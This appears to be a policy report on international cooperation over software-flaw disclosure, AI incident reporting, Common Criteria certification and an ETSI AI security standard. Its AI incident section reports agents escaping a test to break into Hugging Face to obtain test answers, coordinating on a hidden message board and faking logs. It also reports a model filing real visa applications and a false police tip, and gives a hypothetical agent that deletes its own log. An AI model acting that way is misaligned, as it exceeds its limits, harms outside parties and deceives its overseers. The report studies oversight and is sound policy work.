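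Japan had already put the controls into law. In September 2015 Hewlett-Packard withdrew from Mobile Pwn2Own, a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo, citing the difficulty of complying with Japan's export rules. Entrants compete for prize money, and the organisers pass the flaws they find to the manufacturers. Dragos Ruiu, who organised the conference that hosted the contest, said the company had spent more than $1 million on legal research before withdrawing.

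Hewlett-Packard's withdrawal from Mobile Pwn2Own is the best-documented loss of cooperation under the 2013 controls, but the law did not forbid the contest. It returned to Tokyo in October 2016 under a new sponsor, Trend Micro, more than a year before the Wassenaar members relaxed the controls. Trend Micro's headquarters are in Tokyo, which may have made the export rules easier to comply with. Hewlett-Packard seems to have left because it could not be sure what the rules required and judged that finding out would cost too much.

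In December 2017 the members exempted technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". Both definitions require the recipient to be responsible for fixing the problem or coordinating the fix. A researcher in Boston can send attack code to the software's maker in Munich, or to a national response team, without needing a licence under these controls. The exemption does not cover sending it to a colleague abroad who has no such responsibility. The US version of the revised controls took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original decision to impose controls.

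### China's 48-hour rule

China's rules on vulnerabilities, in effect since 1 September 2021, require a company that supplies software or network equipment in China to report a flaw in its product to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about it. The report must identify the product and version and describe the flaw's technical features and likely harm. The deadline applies even if the company has no patch yet, which is usually the case.

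The rules encourage but do not require independent researchers to report flaws to the ministry. Researchers generally may not publish a flaw before the maker has a patch, and they may not give unpublished details to any foreign organisation or person except the product's maker.

A researcher in Shenzhen can still report an iPhone flaw to Apple, but she cannot send it to a foreign response team or discuss it privately with a colleague in Berlin. The restriction matters most for flaws in shared code that dozens of manufacturers have built into their products. People who find such flaws often ask a response team to contact all the manufacturers, but she would have to find and contact each of them herself.

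A German company that sells routers in China must tell the Chinese ministry about a serious flaw within two days of learning of it. If the patch takes 60 days, Chinese officials will know for about 58 days how to attack routers that German hospitals may also use. German officials will know only if the company chooses to tell them or attackers start using the flaw. *Sleight of Hand* (2023), an Atlantic Council study by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, traced how such reports can pass from the ministry to other Chinese organisations, including some with ties to the Ministry of State Security, an intelligence agency.

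The best-known sanction followed the discovery of a flaw in Log4j, a free logging program used in a vast number of other products. On 24 November 2021, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud reported the flaw to the Apache Software Foundation, the American nonprofit that maintains Log4j, as is normal in coordinated disclosure. The flaw became public on about 9 December. Later that month, Chinese media reported that the ministry had suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months from a partnership for sharing information about cyber threats, because it had not promptly told the ministry about the flaw.

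The stated reason for punishing Alibaba Cloud was its failure to tell the ministry about the Log4j flaw. Some accounts treat the action as a punishment for telling foreigners, but the rules allowed the company to tell Apache. Other Chinese companies may well have concluded that they should inform the ministry first, or at least at the same time. That would give the state early knowledge of flaws even where the two-day duty does not clearly apply, as with Alibaba Cloud, which did not make Log4j.

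It is difficult to show that the rules have led Chinese researchers to report fewer flaws abroad. Companies such as Microsoft and Apple publicly credit people who report flaws, and Chinese researchers were still near the top of Microsoft's ranking of outside contributors for 2022. Such lists show that disclosure continued, but they leave out flaws that nobody reported. Comparisons with earlier years are also unreliable, because some of the withdrawal from international work came before the rules. Chinese teams stopped attending the main foreign hacking contests in 2018, three years before the rules, reportedly under government pressure.

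Microsoft wrote in its *Digital Defense Report* for 2022 that Chinese state hackers were using more previously unknown flaws, and that this probably reflected the first full year of the reporting requirement. This explanation is plausible, but attackers worldwide were using many such flaws at the time, and Microsoft did not publicly trace any attack to a company's report to the ministry. The rules clearly give the Chinese state an opportunity to use reported flaws before they are patched, but the public evidence that it has done so is circumstantial.

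### The EU's duty to report exploited flaws

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most products with software or a network connection that companies sell in the EU. Its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, 15 months before most of its other requirements. Article 14 sets these deadlines for manufacturers:

| Report | Flaw that attackers are using | Severe incident affecting a product's security |
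|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after the manufacturer learns of it | 24 hours after the manufacturer learns of it |
| Fuller notification | 72 hours after the manufacturer learns of it | 72 hours after the manufacturer learns of it |
| Final report | 14 days after a fix or workaround is available | One month after the fuller notification |

The manufacturer files each report on a single platform, which sends it to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and to a national response team. That team normally passes the report to its counterparts in other EU countries where the product is sold, but can delay this for security reasons. The manufacturer must also inform affected users.

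The European duty is much narrower than the Chinese one because it begins only after a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw. If a researcher privately reports a flaw that nobody has exploited, the manufacturer can fix it without telling any authority. The German router company in the earlier example would have to inform China within two days but might never have to report the flaw to the EU.

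Dozens of security experts opposed the 24-hour deadline in an open letter in October 2023, while legislators were still negotiating the Act. They feared that governments would hold a running list of unpatched flaws, which hackers would try to steal and intelligence agencies might use. They also thought that hurried reports to officials could disrupt researchers' and makers' work on a patch.

The final Act partly addresses these concerns. The early warning can be very brief, and the 72-hour notification requires general information about the flaw and the attack, which is less useful to a thief than working code. Some attackers also already know about the flaw when the duty applies. But a leak could still let hundreds of attackers use a flaw that one group had been using quietly. The reporting duties have applied for less than three months, too short a time to tell whether researchers have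 changed their behaviour.

Foreign authorities gain little directly from the Act because it sends reports to European bodies. Response teams in Britain or Japan would have to rely on their existing contacts with those bodies for the information. An American manufacturer whose product is under attack in both Europe and China must now report to both on different forms, and the governments involved would not willingly share the information with each other.

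### When an AI agent breaks into a foreign company

An AI agent can find a software flaw and exploit it within minutes, even if its developer only meant to test the agent. In the largest known case, OpenAI's agents got out of an internal test in the summer of 2026 and broke into Hugging Face. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, the agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. About 1,200 of them found a secret message board that agents had set up, and 700 joined the attack. Some also faked parts of their activity logs.

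In a simpler hypothetical case, a developer in San Francisco is testing a new model's hacking skills when a configuration error connects the model to the internet. The model breaks into a logistics company in Osaka, copies customer records and deletes part of its own log. The incident causes $3 million in damage but hurts nobody. The four sets of reporting rules would treat it quite differently.

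| Rule | Recipient | Deadline | Incidents covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery | Deaths or injuries from stolen model weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has enough facts to reasonably believe, that an incident occurred | The same as in California |
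| EU Code of Practice | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Serious incidents involving general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| US federal statement of 9 October 2026 | No particular office named | "Immediately" | "Incidents involving their models", without a definition |

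Both state laws also require the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

California would probably not require a report about the Osaka break-in. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A $3 million theft is far below that. Deleting the log might count as deception, but only if it showed a "materially increased catastrophic risk" and happened outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. Lawyers could argue about that exception, because a hacking test is not obviously designed to provoke deception.

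The state has already taken a narrow view of its reporting law. Jonathan Snow, an official at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing in August that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. The law also did not cover a May incident in which agents that Reuters linked to OpenAI hijacked a German website.

New York requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, which the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls a marked departure from California's 15 days. But the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same four-part definition of an incident as California, so it requires faster reports but none about less serious harm. The shorter deadline would therefore make no difference in Osaka. A developer with annual revenue above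 $500 million that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

Under the EU's Code, the Hugging Face break-in could count as a serious cybersecurity breach, with a first report due within five days. That depends on whether the Act covers models still being tested, which lawyers dispute. OpenAI did notify EU authorities about the break-in, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The company did not have to report it to its own state.

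### The federal demand of October 2026

In mid-September, Merken and Scarcella (2026) found no general US duty to report dangerous AI behaviour in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*. Publicly listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, but a developer that discovers alarming behaviour in a test may not have to publish anything.

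Three weeks later Anthropic told the government that one of its models had filed 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that the model was supposed to fill in a practice form and found the real one when the practice version failed to load. On 9 October the leaders of the White House's AI task force responded that companies "must immediately disclose" incidents and that this was "not optional". *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reproduces the full statement and notes that it did not explain how officials would enforce the requirement.

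The statement set no deadline in hours, no penalty and no minimum level of harm. The Osaka break-in would clearly be an incident in the ordinary sense of the word, but a chatbot that sends one unwanted email might be one too. Officials have since started to work out the details. Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, is to build a reporting system that warns the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, according to Stan.

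A week after the statement, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by NIST, NSA and CISA, gave a more precise definition. A "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set, whether or not an outsider is harmed. If a hacker tricks an agent into misbehaving, the agencies do not treat the agent's actions as the main cause of a control incident, because someone instructed them. They also define a near-miss as an event that could foreseeably have become an incident but didn't. The practices are voluntary and include notifying the government and coordinating with affected parties.

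The Osaka case and the visa applications would both easily fit this definition. The same year's events could therefore count as several control incidents under the federal definition and none under California's. A foreign safety institute trying to learn how often American agents escape their tests would get very different answers from the two sets of figures.

GovAI would move the state and EU rules closer to the federal definition. It recommends mandatory reports of near-misses and of incidents during training, testing and internal use, with independent investigations of the serious ones. It also suggests trying out legal protection for companies that report early. Hoefer explains that companies might hesitate to report because a frank account of which safeguards failed and what engineers knew, though useful to other developers, could also help someone suing the company. Sharing that account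 with a foreign regulator would add another possible source of penalties.

The deadlines may matter less than they seem to, because they generally start when the developer learns of the incident. In July, another Anthropic model sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October, according to Hoefer. A 72-hour or 15-day deadline would not have started until Anthropic noticed, more than two months after the tip, so better monitoring would have helped the police much more than a shorter deadline.

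### Whether anyone must tell Japan

None of the four rules expressly requires the developer to inform the Japanese government. The closest is the duty in California and New York to tell an "appropriate" authority within 24 hours. If the agent had disabled equipment in an Osaka hospital, that authority could reasonably be a Japanese one. But neither state's law mentions foreign authorities, and a developer might argue that calling the American police was enough.

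California and New York could share the reports they receive with some other government bodies. California's law allows reports to go to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies. New York's office may choose to send reports to "other governmental entities", which might include a foreign ministry. Both states exempt the reports from public-records requests. Their annual summaries will be anonymous, and New York's first is not due until 2028.

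Under Europe's rule, the report would go to the EU's AI Office wherever the victim was, because the Code covers the model. If the agent had broken into a company in Hamburg, German officials might also be told. If the company were in Osaka, the AI Office might know within five days, while the Japanese government might not be told at all.

The federal statement also leaves out foreign governments, but it helps their companies. It calls for developers to work with the owners of affected systems, and for Anthropic to be fully open with the "entities involved". If the developer tells the company in Hamburg, that company may itself have to inform the authorities. Under the GDPR, for example, it would normally have 72 hours to report a breach of personal data, unless the breach was unlikely to put people at risk. The victim's government can therefore learn of the break-in from the victim, but only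 if the developer or the victim notices it and the victim's national law requires a report.

The Cyber Resilience Act might also require a report if the agent used an unknown flaw in a product on sale in Europe. The manufacturer must report a flaw when there is reliable evidence that a "malicious actor" has exploited it. It is unclear whether that term covers an agent that nobody told to attack anyone. Its developer had no malicious intent, and courts have little experience of attributing intent to software. Until regulators settle this, a cautious manufacturer would report the flaw.

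These gaps in the rules hinder cooperation less than China's limits on telling foreigners. None of the four AI rules forbids a developer from contacting the Japanese government, and OpenAI's notice to the EU shows that a developer can contact authorities abroad. But the laws set a deadline, and sometimes a penalty, only for telling one government, so a company in an emergency will probably report to its own government first. California and New York have a partial model for fixing this. Each can accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal reporting rule in place of its own, though New York then requires a copy of the report. Neither law extends this to foreign rules, but a similar clause could let one report serve several countries.

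### The American clearinghouse for software flaws

AI also changes ordinary vulnerability disclosure because it finds flaws faster than people can fix them. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains that the US executive order of June 2026 gave the Treasury 30 days to set up a clearinghouse for this work. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and power companies, can join voluntarily.

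Its tasks, according to the law firm Alston & Bird, are to coordinate scans for flaws, confirm what the scans find, and prioritize repairs and the distribution of patches. Coordination saves effort when several companies use similar models to scan the same widely used program. Confirmation matters because a model can report flaws that do not exist, and each false report takes up a maintainer's time. If a model finds 500 possible flaws in a week and the maintainers can repair 20, someone has to decide which 20 to repair first.

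Neither firm's account includes foreign governments or response teams in the clearinghouse. Foreign companies will still have to be told about some of its findings, because only the maker can properly repair a closed-source product. If the clearinghouse confirms a flaw in software from the German company SAP, for example, someone must tell SAP before customers can get a patch, which would then protect users in every country. Until the patch is released, German officials would have no right to know about the flaw, while the US Treasury and the American banks in the scheme might.

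This resembles the Chinese system in that a national government collects information about unpatched flaws in products used worldwide. But the American scheme is voluntary, and the published descriptions mention no ban on telling foreigners. A participating company could inform ENISA or Japan's response team itself, unless it had agreed to keep the clearinghouse's findings confidential. Allied governments could also ask to join, as they sought to do with Anthropic's restricted models in June, but for now the Treasury would decide whether to admit them.

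## Common Criteria: countries that accept each other's security tests

Since the late 1990s, many governments have accepted each other's security tests of finished products such as firewalls, operating systems and smart cards. The tests follow an international standard called the Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408), and the countries that accept the results belong to the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA). Each member keeps its own purchasing rules.

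### What the laboratory tests

Common Criteria requirements vary by product. The manufacturer writes a security target, a document that lists the product's claimed security functions and specifies which part of the product the laboratory will examine. In *SoK*, a study based partly on his work as an evaluator in an American laboratory, Patel (2026) stresses that laboratories test a product only against its security target. If the security target leaves user logins to a separate company directory, the laboratory assumes that logins work.

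Protection profiles make products easier to compare. A profile sets the requirements for a whole category, such as network devices, and the manufacturer copies them into its security target. Governments, manufacturers and laboratories from several countries write "collaborative" profiles together.

The standard also has seven evaluation assurance levels, from EAL1 to EAL7. A higher level means the laboratory examined the product more deeply, not that the product has more security features. At EAL1, the laboratory mainly checks that the product works as documented, while at EAL7 the manufacturer must supply a formal, mathematical account of the design. The United States no longer grades products by these levels in its own scheme and instead requires each product to match a protection profile exactly.

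A national certification body, usually part of a government cybersecurity agency, licenses the laboratories, reviews their work and issues the certificates. The manufacturer chooses the laboratory and pays it.

### One firewall in two countries

Suppose a Californian company wants to sell a firewall to an American agency and a German ministry. It picks the collaborative profile for firewalls, writes a security target and hires an American laboratory.

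The laboratory first follows the company's manual to set up the firewall in the exact configuration that the certificate will cover. Then it works through a published list of tests for network devices. The ND iTC (2025), an international group of manufacturers, officials and laboratories, maintains the list. A tester might offer the firewall a deliberately broken digital certificate and record the traffic to see whether it refuses the connection for the right reason. If the company claims twelve encryption options and the tester finds nine, testing of that requirement stops until the company changes the product or the claim. The laboratory also searches public sources for known flaws and tries to exploit any that might apply.

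The testing lab's full report goes only to the American certification body, the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP). If NIAP is satisfied, it publishes the certificate, a shorter report and the security target. The German ministry can then rely on the American certificate. If a test costs $300,000 and five countries would each have required their own, recognition saves the company $1.2 million.

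But recognition does not require the ministry to buy the firewall. American agencies that run national security systems, for example, must buy products tested against NIAP's profiles. A German certificate based on other requirements would be valid in the United States but would not qualify the product for sale to those agencies.

The certificate also covers only one version of the product. For example, sec-certs' *Common Criteria*, a public database, lists an American certificate for a Juniper network switch. That certificate names the software release, Junos OS 24.2R2, and is valid for two years from June 2026.

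### Members, issuers and exceptions

The CCRA had 36 members by August 2025, according to the Common Criteria Portal's *News and Events*. ICCC's *Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA) New Member Signing Ceremony* (2026) lists a September 2026 ceremony for more countries. Only some members issue certificates (18 in March 2023), and the others just accept them. Members need not be close allies. India and Pakistan both signed the current text in 2014, and Bangladesh and Ukraine joined within a month of each other in 2025.

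A country that wants to issue certificates must let experts from other members watch its certification body at work. Similar checks follow, normally every five years. These checks are probably the most important part of the arrangement, because a German official has no other way to know how carefully NIAP reviews a laboratory in California.

Members can also stop testing products and still accept other members' certificates. Britain stopped issuing certificates in 2019 but still accepts foreign ones. There was little demand in its market, and its cybersecurity agency thought that tests of single products mattered less than before. Singapore left in 2015 because it could not staff its programme properly. It rejoined the next year as a member that only accepted certificates, and began issuing them in 2019.

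Article 3 of the arrangement lets a member refuse a certificate if accepting it would conflict with national or EU law. It specifically mentions products that will protect classified information. The German ministry could use the American certificate for its office network but require a German test for a network that carries classified information. This exception allowed governments to join without relying on foreign laboratories for systems where a mistake would do them the most harm.

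### Why members cut the cap

Until 2014, members recognised certificates up to EAL4 for any product, as the testing company atsec (2012) explained while the change was under discussion. Under the text that took effect on 8 September 2014, they recognise certificates only up to EAL2, unless the product follows a collaborative profile, in which case recognition can extend to requirements from EAL4. According to the Common Criteria Portal's *Certified Products* page, a higher certificate without such a profile is treated abroad as no higher than EAL2. Members had three years to adjust.

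The official reasons were cost, speed and consistency. In its *CCRA Vision Statement* (2012), the CCRA Management Committee expected collaborative profiles to produce repeatable and comparable results, and all members agreed. Two unnamed countries objected to the EAL2 limit on evaluations that don't use these profiles.

The official reasons explain why members wanted shared profiles, but do not explain as clearly why they stopped recognising each other's EAL3 and EAL4 certificates outside those profiles. In *Programming the Evaluation Robot* (2012), Gerald Krummeck, who ran atsec's German laboratory, wrote that some countries had apparently concluded that they could not trust others' certificates at the levels they used to accept. He did not name the countries, and his business sold the expert judgement that he accused the reform of replacing with checklists. A reader replied that the real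 problem was that tests were expensive and so slow that manufacturers had stopped selling the products by the time the certificates arrived.

Krummeck's account fits the terms better, though both accounts could be true. At EAL4, much depends on how the individual laboratory works. After more than a decade of working together under a common standard and method, members still recognised EAL4 evaluations where they had agreed on the tests in advance, but withdrew recognition where they would have had to trust the laboratory's judgement.

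A smaller European group, known as SOG-IS, kept recognising much higher levels for some products. In a special category for smart cards, it at first recognised certification bodies only from Germany, France, Britain and the Netherlands, according to Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI). These countries' laboratories specialised in such cards and exchanged attack methods in confidence. Governments were evidently willing to accept tests that are hard to check, but only from a few partners whose testers they knew well.

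### The EU scheme and the countries outside

The EU has since turned the European agreement into law. Its Common Criteria scheme, the EUCC, began operating on 27 February 2025, according to Thales' *Introducing EUCC*, and replaced SOG-IS after a transition that ended in early 2026. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482*, certificates come at two levels, "substantial" and "high", depending on how thoroughly the laboratory looked for exploitable flaws. Regulation strengthened cooperation in this case, because every EU country must now recognise certificates issued in the others.

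The scheme also opened certification to private companies. *One Year of EUCC*, by atsec, reports that the company's certification body may issue certificates at the "high" level and has approved two of atsec's own laboratories. Because the certification body and the laboratories belong to the same group, a foreign government has an obvious reason to question the arrangement. The regulation addresses this by having certification bodies assess one another, much as CCRA members do.

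The benefits apply mostly within the EU. France certified a smart-card application at EAL5 under the EUCC in May 2026. Spain must accept that certificate in full, but Japan only has to treat it as EAL2 unless the certificate follows a collaborative profile. A country outside the EU needs an agreement under Article 44 of the regulation before its certificates count as EUCC certificates. As a CCRA member, Germany still accepts American certificates. But the Cyber Resilience Act allows the Commission to make European certification compulsory for some critical products, and the Californian firewall company might then need a second certificate. The rules may change again, since the Commission proposed in January 2026 to replace the Cybersecurity Act, the law the EUCC is based on (European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026)).

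China and Russia have both adopted versions of ISO/IEC 15408 as national standards, but neither has ever joined the CCRA. If China became an issuer, American agencies would be expected to accept certificates from a Chinese government body, and Chinese experts could take part in checking NIAP. Neither the American nor the Chinese government is likely to want that, even if their testing standards are similar.

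### Does certification find real flaws?

Testing takes months or years and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, according to Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) in *sec-certs*. Patel gives the same range but takes it from them.

Janovsky and colleagues matched certified products against the main US database of software flaws and found at least one known flaw in products covered by 88 of 1,631 active certificates, or about 5%. This figure is a minimum, because their software could link only 13% of all certificates, active and archived, to any entry in the database's product catalogue, and smart card makers seldom report flaws there. Of the flaws they matched, 59% became public after the product's certification. The other 41% were already public at certification, but these may include flaws in features that the security target excluded.

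Products certified at higher levels had somewhat less severe flaws (a correlation of −0.28, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship), but not noticeably fewer of them. The study cannot show that the deeper testing caused the difference, because a manufacturer that pays for a high level may also write better software. It also did not compare certified products with similar uncertified ones.

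The evidence on the other side also has a large gap, because when a laboratory finds a flaw and the manufacturer repairs it before certification, the record stays in a confidential report. Patel's examples suggest that laboratories regularly find, and manufacturers repair, mismatches between what a company claims and what its product does. The search for unknown weaknesses is much shallower. In tests against American profiles, the laboratory only has to consider an attacker with limited time, standard equipment and public knowledge. Researchers once defeated a certified card-payment terminal by making a small hole in its case and attaching a paperclip to a wire inside. Patel worked at one laboratory between 2019 and 2021 and says he had the least first-hand knowledge of vulnerability analysis, but the limit on the attacker is in the published rules.

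Certification can also discourage repairs, because a manufacturer that patches a flaw in its firewall no longer has the certified version. A quicker procedure exists for minor updates, but Janovsky and colleagues found one such update that came three years after certification and fixed three flaws that had been public before the certificate was issued. *Chain of trust* (2024), a related study, found that some manufacturers responded to a flaw by narrowing what the certificate covered.

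Recognising a certificate does not ensure that warnings reach everyone who relies on it. In 2017 researchers found that certified chips from the German company Infineon generated weak encryption keys, a flaw called ROCA. A memo sent to EU governments on 20 June named two affected products. Estonia's identity cards used a different chip with the same faulty code, but the memo gave Estonian officials too little information to realise this. They learned of the problem in early September, shortly before local elections in which people could vote online with those cards.

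### Lighter agreements

Some countries recognise each other's simpler tests. France and Germany each run a scheme that gives a laboratory a fixed amount of time, usually about 25 working days in France, to attack a product and report what it finds. Their agreement, ANSSI's *BSZ CSPN mutual recognition agreement*, commits both countries to keep the schemes comparable and to build trust in each other's technical judgement through open debate. The fixed period keeps the price predictable and gives foreign officials a rough idea of how hard the testers tried, unlike an unspecified "penetration test".

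Singapore's Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme, which began in 2020, is cheaper still. It covers consumer devices such as cameras, smart speakers and door locks, and has four levels. Level 1 sets basic requirements, such as security updates and no universal default password. Level 2 adds requirements for how the company develops the product. For both levels, the company mostly declares compliance and supplies evidence. Laboratory testing begins at level 3, where laboratories scan the software for common errors and known flaws. At level 4, they try to break into the device.

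Singapore has agreements with Finland (2021), Germany (2022) and South Korea (2024). It treats a device with the Finnish label as meeting level 3 of its own scheme and one with the German label as meeting level 2. The lower rating makes sense because the German label rests largely on the manufacturer's own declaration. The countries only had to agree which Singaporean level each foreign label matched, without first making their labels identical.

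These agreements were fairly easy to reach because the stakes are low. A weak password on a baby monitor can harm a family, but no government relies on the label to protect its secrets. The requirements are also simple to check, so two laboratories will seldom disagree about, for example, whether every camera ships with the same default password.

### What AI testing could borrow

Several parts of this system would work for AI with little change. Safety institutes could watch each other run tests and review the logs, as CCRA members do with certification bodies. The guidance that the institutes' international network published in July 2026 could become something like a collaborative profile if members added the tasks, the settings and the number of attempts. Governments could also agree on which laboratories they accept. Faveri and colleagues point out that two international accreditation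 networks, IAF and ILAC, already let countries rely on each other's checks of certifiers and laboratories, though someone would have to extend them to AI. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) counts membership of these networks as one sign that a country can recognise AI certification across borders. That seems generous, because an accreditor can confirm that a laboratory follows a test method competently only if there is a method to check against.

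The speed at which models change is a more obvious obstacle. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and had released two successors by November, so a six-month evaluation would have certified a model two versions old. AI tests can be much quicker, as CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 was, but a developer can change a hosted model's filters overnight without renaming the model. A foreign official would need to know that the model on sale is the one that was tested. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests running tests inside secure areas of a chip, which could confirm that the weights and code match without revealing them. It also warns that existing chips may not withstand attacks by a well-funded government.

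The tester's skill matters even more for AI models, because a firewall test mostly compares the product with a list of claims, while a test of hacking ability looks for the most that a model can do. That makes it closer to the search for unknown weaknesses, the part of a Common Criteria test that depends most on judgement. If AISI's logs show a model breaking into a practice network, another government can be confident that the model can do it. But if AISI can't get the model to break in, a better tester might succeed. The failure could also be bad luck, since a model that succeeds in 5% of attempts will fail ten times in a row about 60% of the time. Governments could therefore accept each other's findings that a model is dangerous well before they accept findings that a model is safe.

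Common Criteria testing already involves some secrecy. Laboratories keep their full reports confidential, and Europe's smart-card testers shared attack methods only among themselves. But buyers can read the security target and usually the list of tests. The NSA's classified AI tests give foreign governments no equivalent information, so only a few governments with cleared staff could recognise them, if any.

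The remaining issue is what counts as a pass. A protection profile lists requirements that a firewall either meets or fails. Patel doubts that anyone yet knows what to require of a machine-learning component, whose behaviour cannot be written out as a list. Governments also disagree about how much danger is acceptable, but they could recognise each other's measurements and let each country decide whether a product passes.

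An agreement on these lines would need to settle at least five things:

- how to identify the exact model, filters and tools that the laboratory tested;
- which tasks and settings to use, and how much time and computing power the testers must spend;
- who checks the laboratories, and how often;
- which changes to a model cancel the result or require a partial retest;
- who must hear about it if a later test contradicts the first.

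The fourth item comes from the manufacturers that had to choose between a patch and a certificate, and the fifth from Estonia's experience. None of the five requires countries to have the same AI law, but each country would have to let its officials use a foreign result, as Article 39 of the EU AI Act does for a narrow range of products.

Countries could most easily start with simple checks, as they did for connected devices. They could recognise each other's findings on whether a developer accepts reports of flaws from outsiders, logs its agents' actions and protects its model weights from theft. A label based on such checks would not show whether the model can break into a bank's computer systems, though buyers might easily assume that it did.

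## How a British code on AI security became a European standard

Governments must agree on how companies should protect model weights and log their systems' actions before they can accept each other's checks on those practices. In December 2025, ETSI adopted EN 304 223, a European standard that covers both. Nearly all of its text comes from a voluntary code that the British government published in January 2025. The standard deals with attacks on AI systems, but not with how well a model could carry out attacks itself, which is a large part of what safety institutes test.

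### From London to ETSI

The UK government published its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* on 31 January 2025. Its 13 principles range from staff training to the disposal of old models. They address threats that ordinary software rarely faces, such as data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful material in a model's training data.

The government had asked for comments between May and August 2024. Of the respondents, 80% endorsed its plan, and between 83% and 90% supported each principle. People who answer such consultations are not a random sample, but no principle met wide opposition. The code also built on 2023 guidelines from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which 19 international partners had endorsed.

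Ministers planned from the start to take the code to ETSI. The drafters used "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, as standards bodies do, and the government promised to update its own code to match whatever ETSI agreed. Britain's 2018 code for connected household devices had already become the basis of an ETSI standard that Singapore's device labels draw on.

| Date | Document | Who approved it |
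|---|---|---|
| 31 January 2025 | UK code | The British government |
| April 2025 | Technical specification TS 104 223 | ETSI's committee on securing AI |
| 8 December 2025 | European standard EN 304 223 | National standards organisations |

The committee approved the specification within 11 weeks without needing a national vote, but a European standard requires one. According to ETSI's *Standards making process*, national organisations consult people in their own countries and then vote. Each country has one vote, weighted by a formula that ETSI's members have agreed, and a draft passes with at least 71% of the weighted votes cast.

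Voting on EN 304 223 ran from 8 September to 8 December 2025, and ETSI adopted the standard on the last day. Technical comments would have gone back to the committee, and any resulting changes would have gone to a second, 60-day vote. The same-day adoption therefore suggests that the national organisations had few, if any, technical objections.

ETSI's *A world first* (2026) lists the participants, who included two British government bodies, companies, academics, other countries' cyber agencies and experts from the European committee that writes standards for the AI Act. The article is promotional and doesn't specify how much each participant contributed. Since the final text is so close to the code, most of the outside influence probably came during the British consultation.

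### What the two versions require

The clauses on protecting training data and documenting changes hardly differ between the first and last versions:

| Subject | UK code | EN 304 223 |
|---|---|---|
| Access to training data | Companies "shall protect sensitive data, such as training or test data" (5.4) | The same words, with a pointer to another clause (5.2.1-4) |
| Confidential data or model weights | Developers "shall put proportionate protections in place" (5.4.2) | The same words (5.2.1-4.2) |
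| Public training data | Developers "shall document how they obtained the public training data" (8.2) | The same words (5.2.4-2) |
| Changes to a model's instructions or settings | Developers "should" keep an audit log and "may" share it (8.3) | Developers "should" keep an audit log and "can" share it (5.2.4-3) |

Suppose a Dutch company trains a system to rank job applicants, using old applications and public careers websites. The company must keep an inventory of its data and models, restrict access to the applications, and check the data for errors and malicious content. It must repeat those checks when it revises the model in response to user feedback.

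The company must also record where the public data came from and how the model uses it. The standard recommends noting each page's address and the time it was copied. If researchers later find that somebody filled a website with fake profiles for two days in March to make models favour graduates of one college, the company can check whether it copied the site on those days.

Now suppose an engineer changes the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each task, so that the model ignores gaps in employment. An audit log would show when the ranking changed and why. The log is only recommended, but another principle requires an audit trail covering how the company manages its prompts. A company with no record of the change would struggle to show that it had met that requirement.

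ETSI made larger changes elsewhere. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), ETSI's April specification, listed 21 outside documents as "necessary" for applying the text, including OpenAI's 2023 safety framework and guidance from Google. Read literally, this meant a developer needed an American company's policy to follow a European specification. The December standard, which has the same title, lists them all only as background reading. ETSI also added notes on how the standard's roles correspond to those in the AI Act and replaced "UK consumers" with "consumers".

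The editing missed a definition that still refers to "the voluntary Code", and two new cross-references seem to be swapped. The one for securing data leads to the clause on suppliers, and the one for open-source software leads to the clause on infrastructure.

### Why the code travelled so easily

The code was voluntary, so no government had to change a law to accept it, and Britain had no law of its own to defend. The code's content was already partly international, since its cited sources include guidance from American, Australian, German and EU agencies and from large American companies. Foreign companies can join ETSI and take part in its committees directly, which gave them a second chance to object.

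Governments could also agree on security more easily than on what a chatbot should say about Tiananmen Square, because hardly anyone wants strangers to tamper with training data. The 19 endorsements of the 2023 guidelines suggest that many governments already agreed on the main points. Britain mainly contributed a finished draft in the right format, which saved ETSI's committee a lot of work.

The wording also leaves much open to interpretation. "Proportionate" protection could mean a password in one company and a guarded server room in another. Organisations that deploy an AI system must apply security controls, but they may take into account the cost and their own "corporate risk tolerance". National bodies could easily support the text because they did not have to settle how much risk is acceptable. ETSI has since written a guide to assessing conformance, TS 104 216, which may narrow the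 differences in interpretation.

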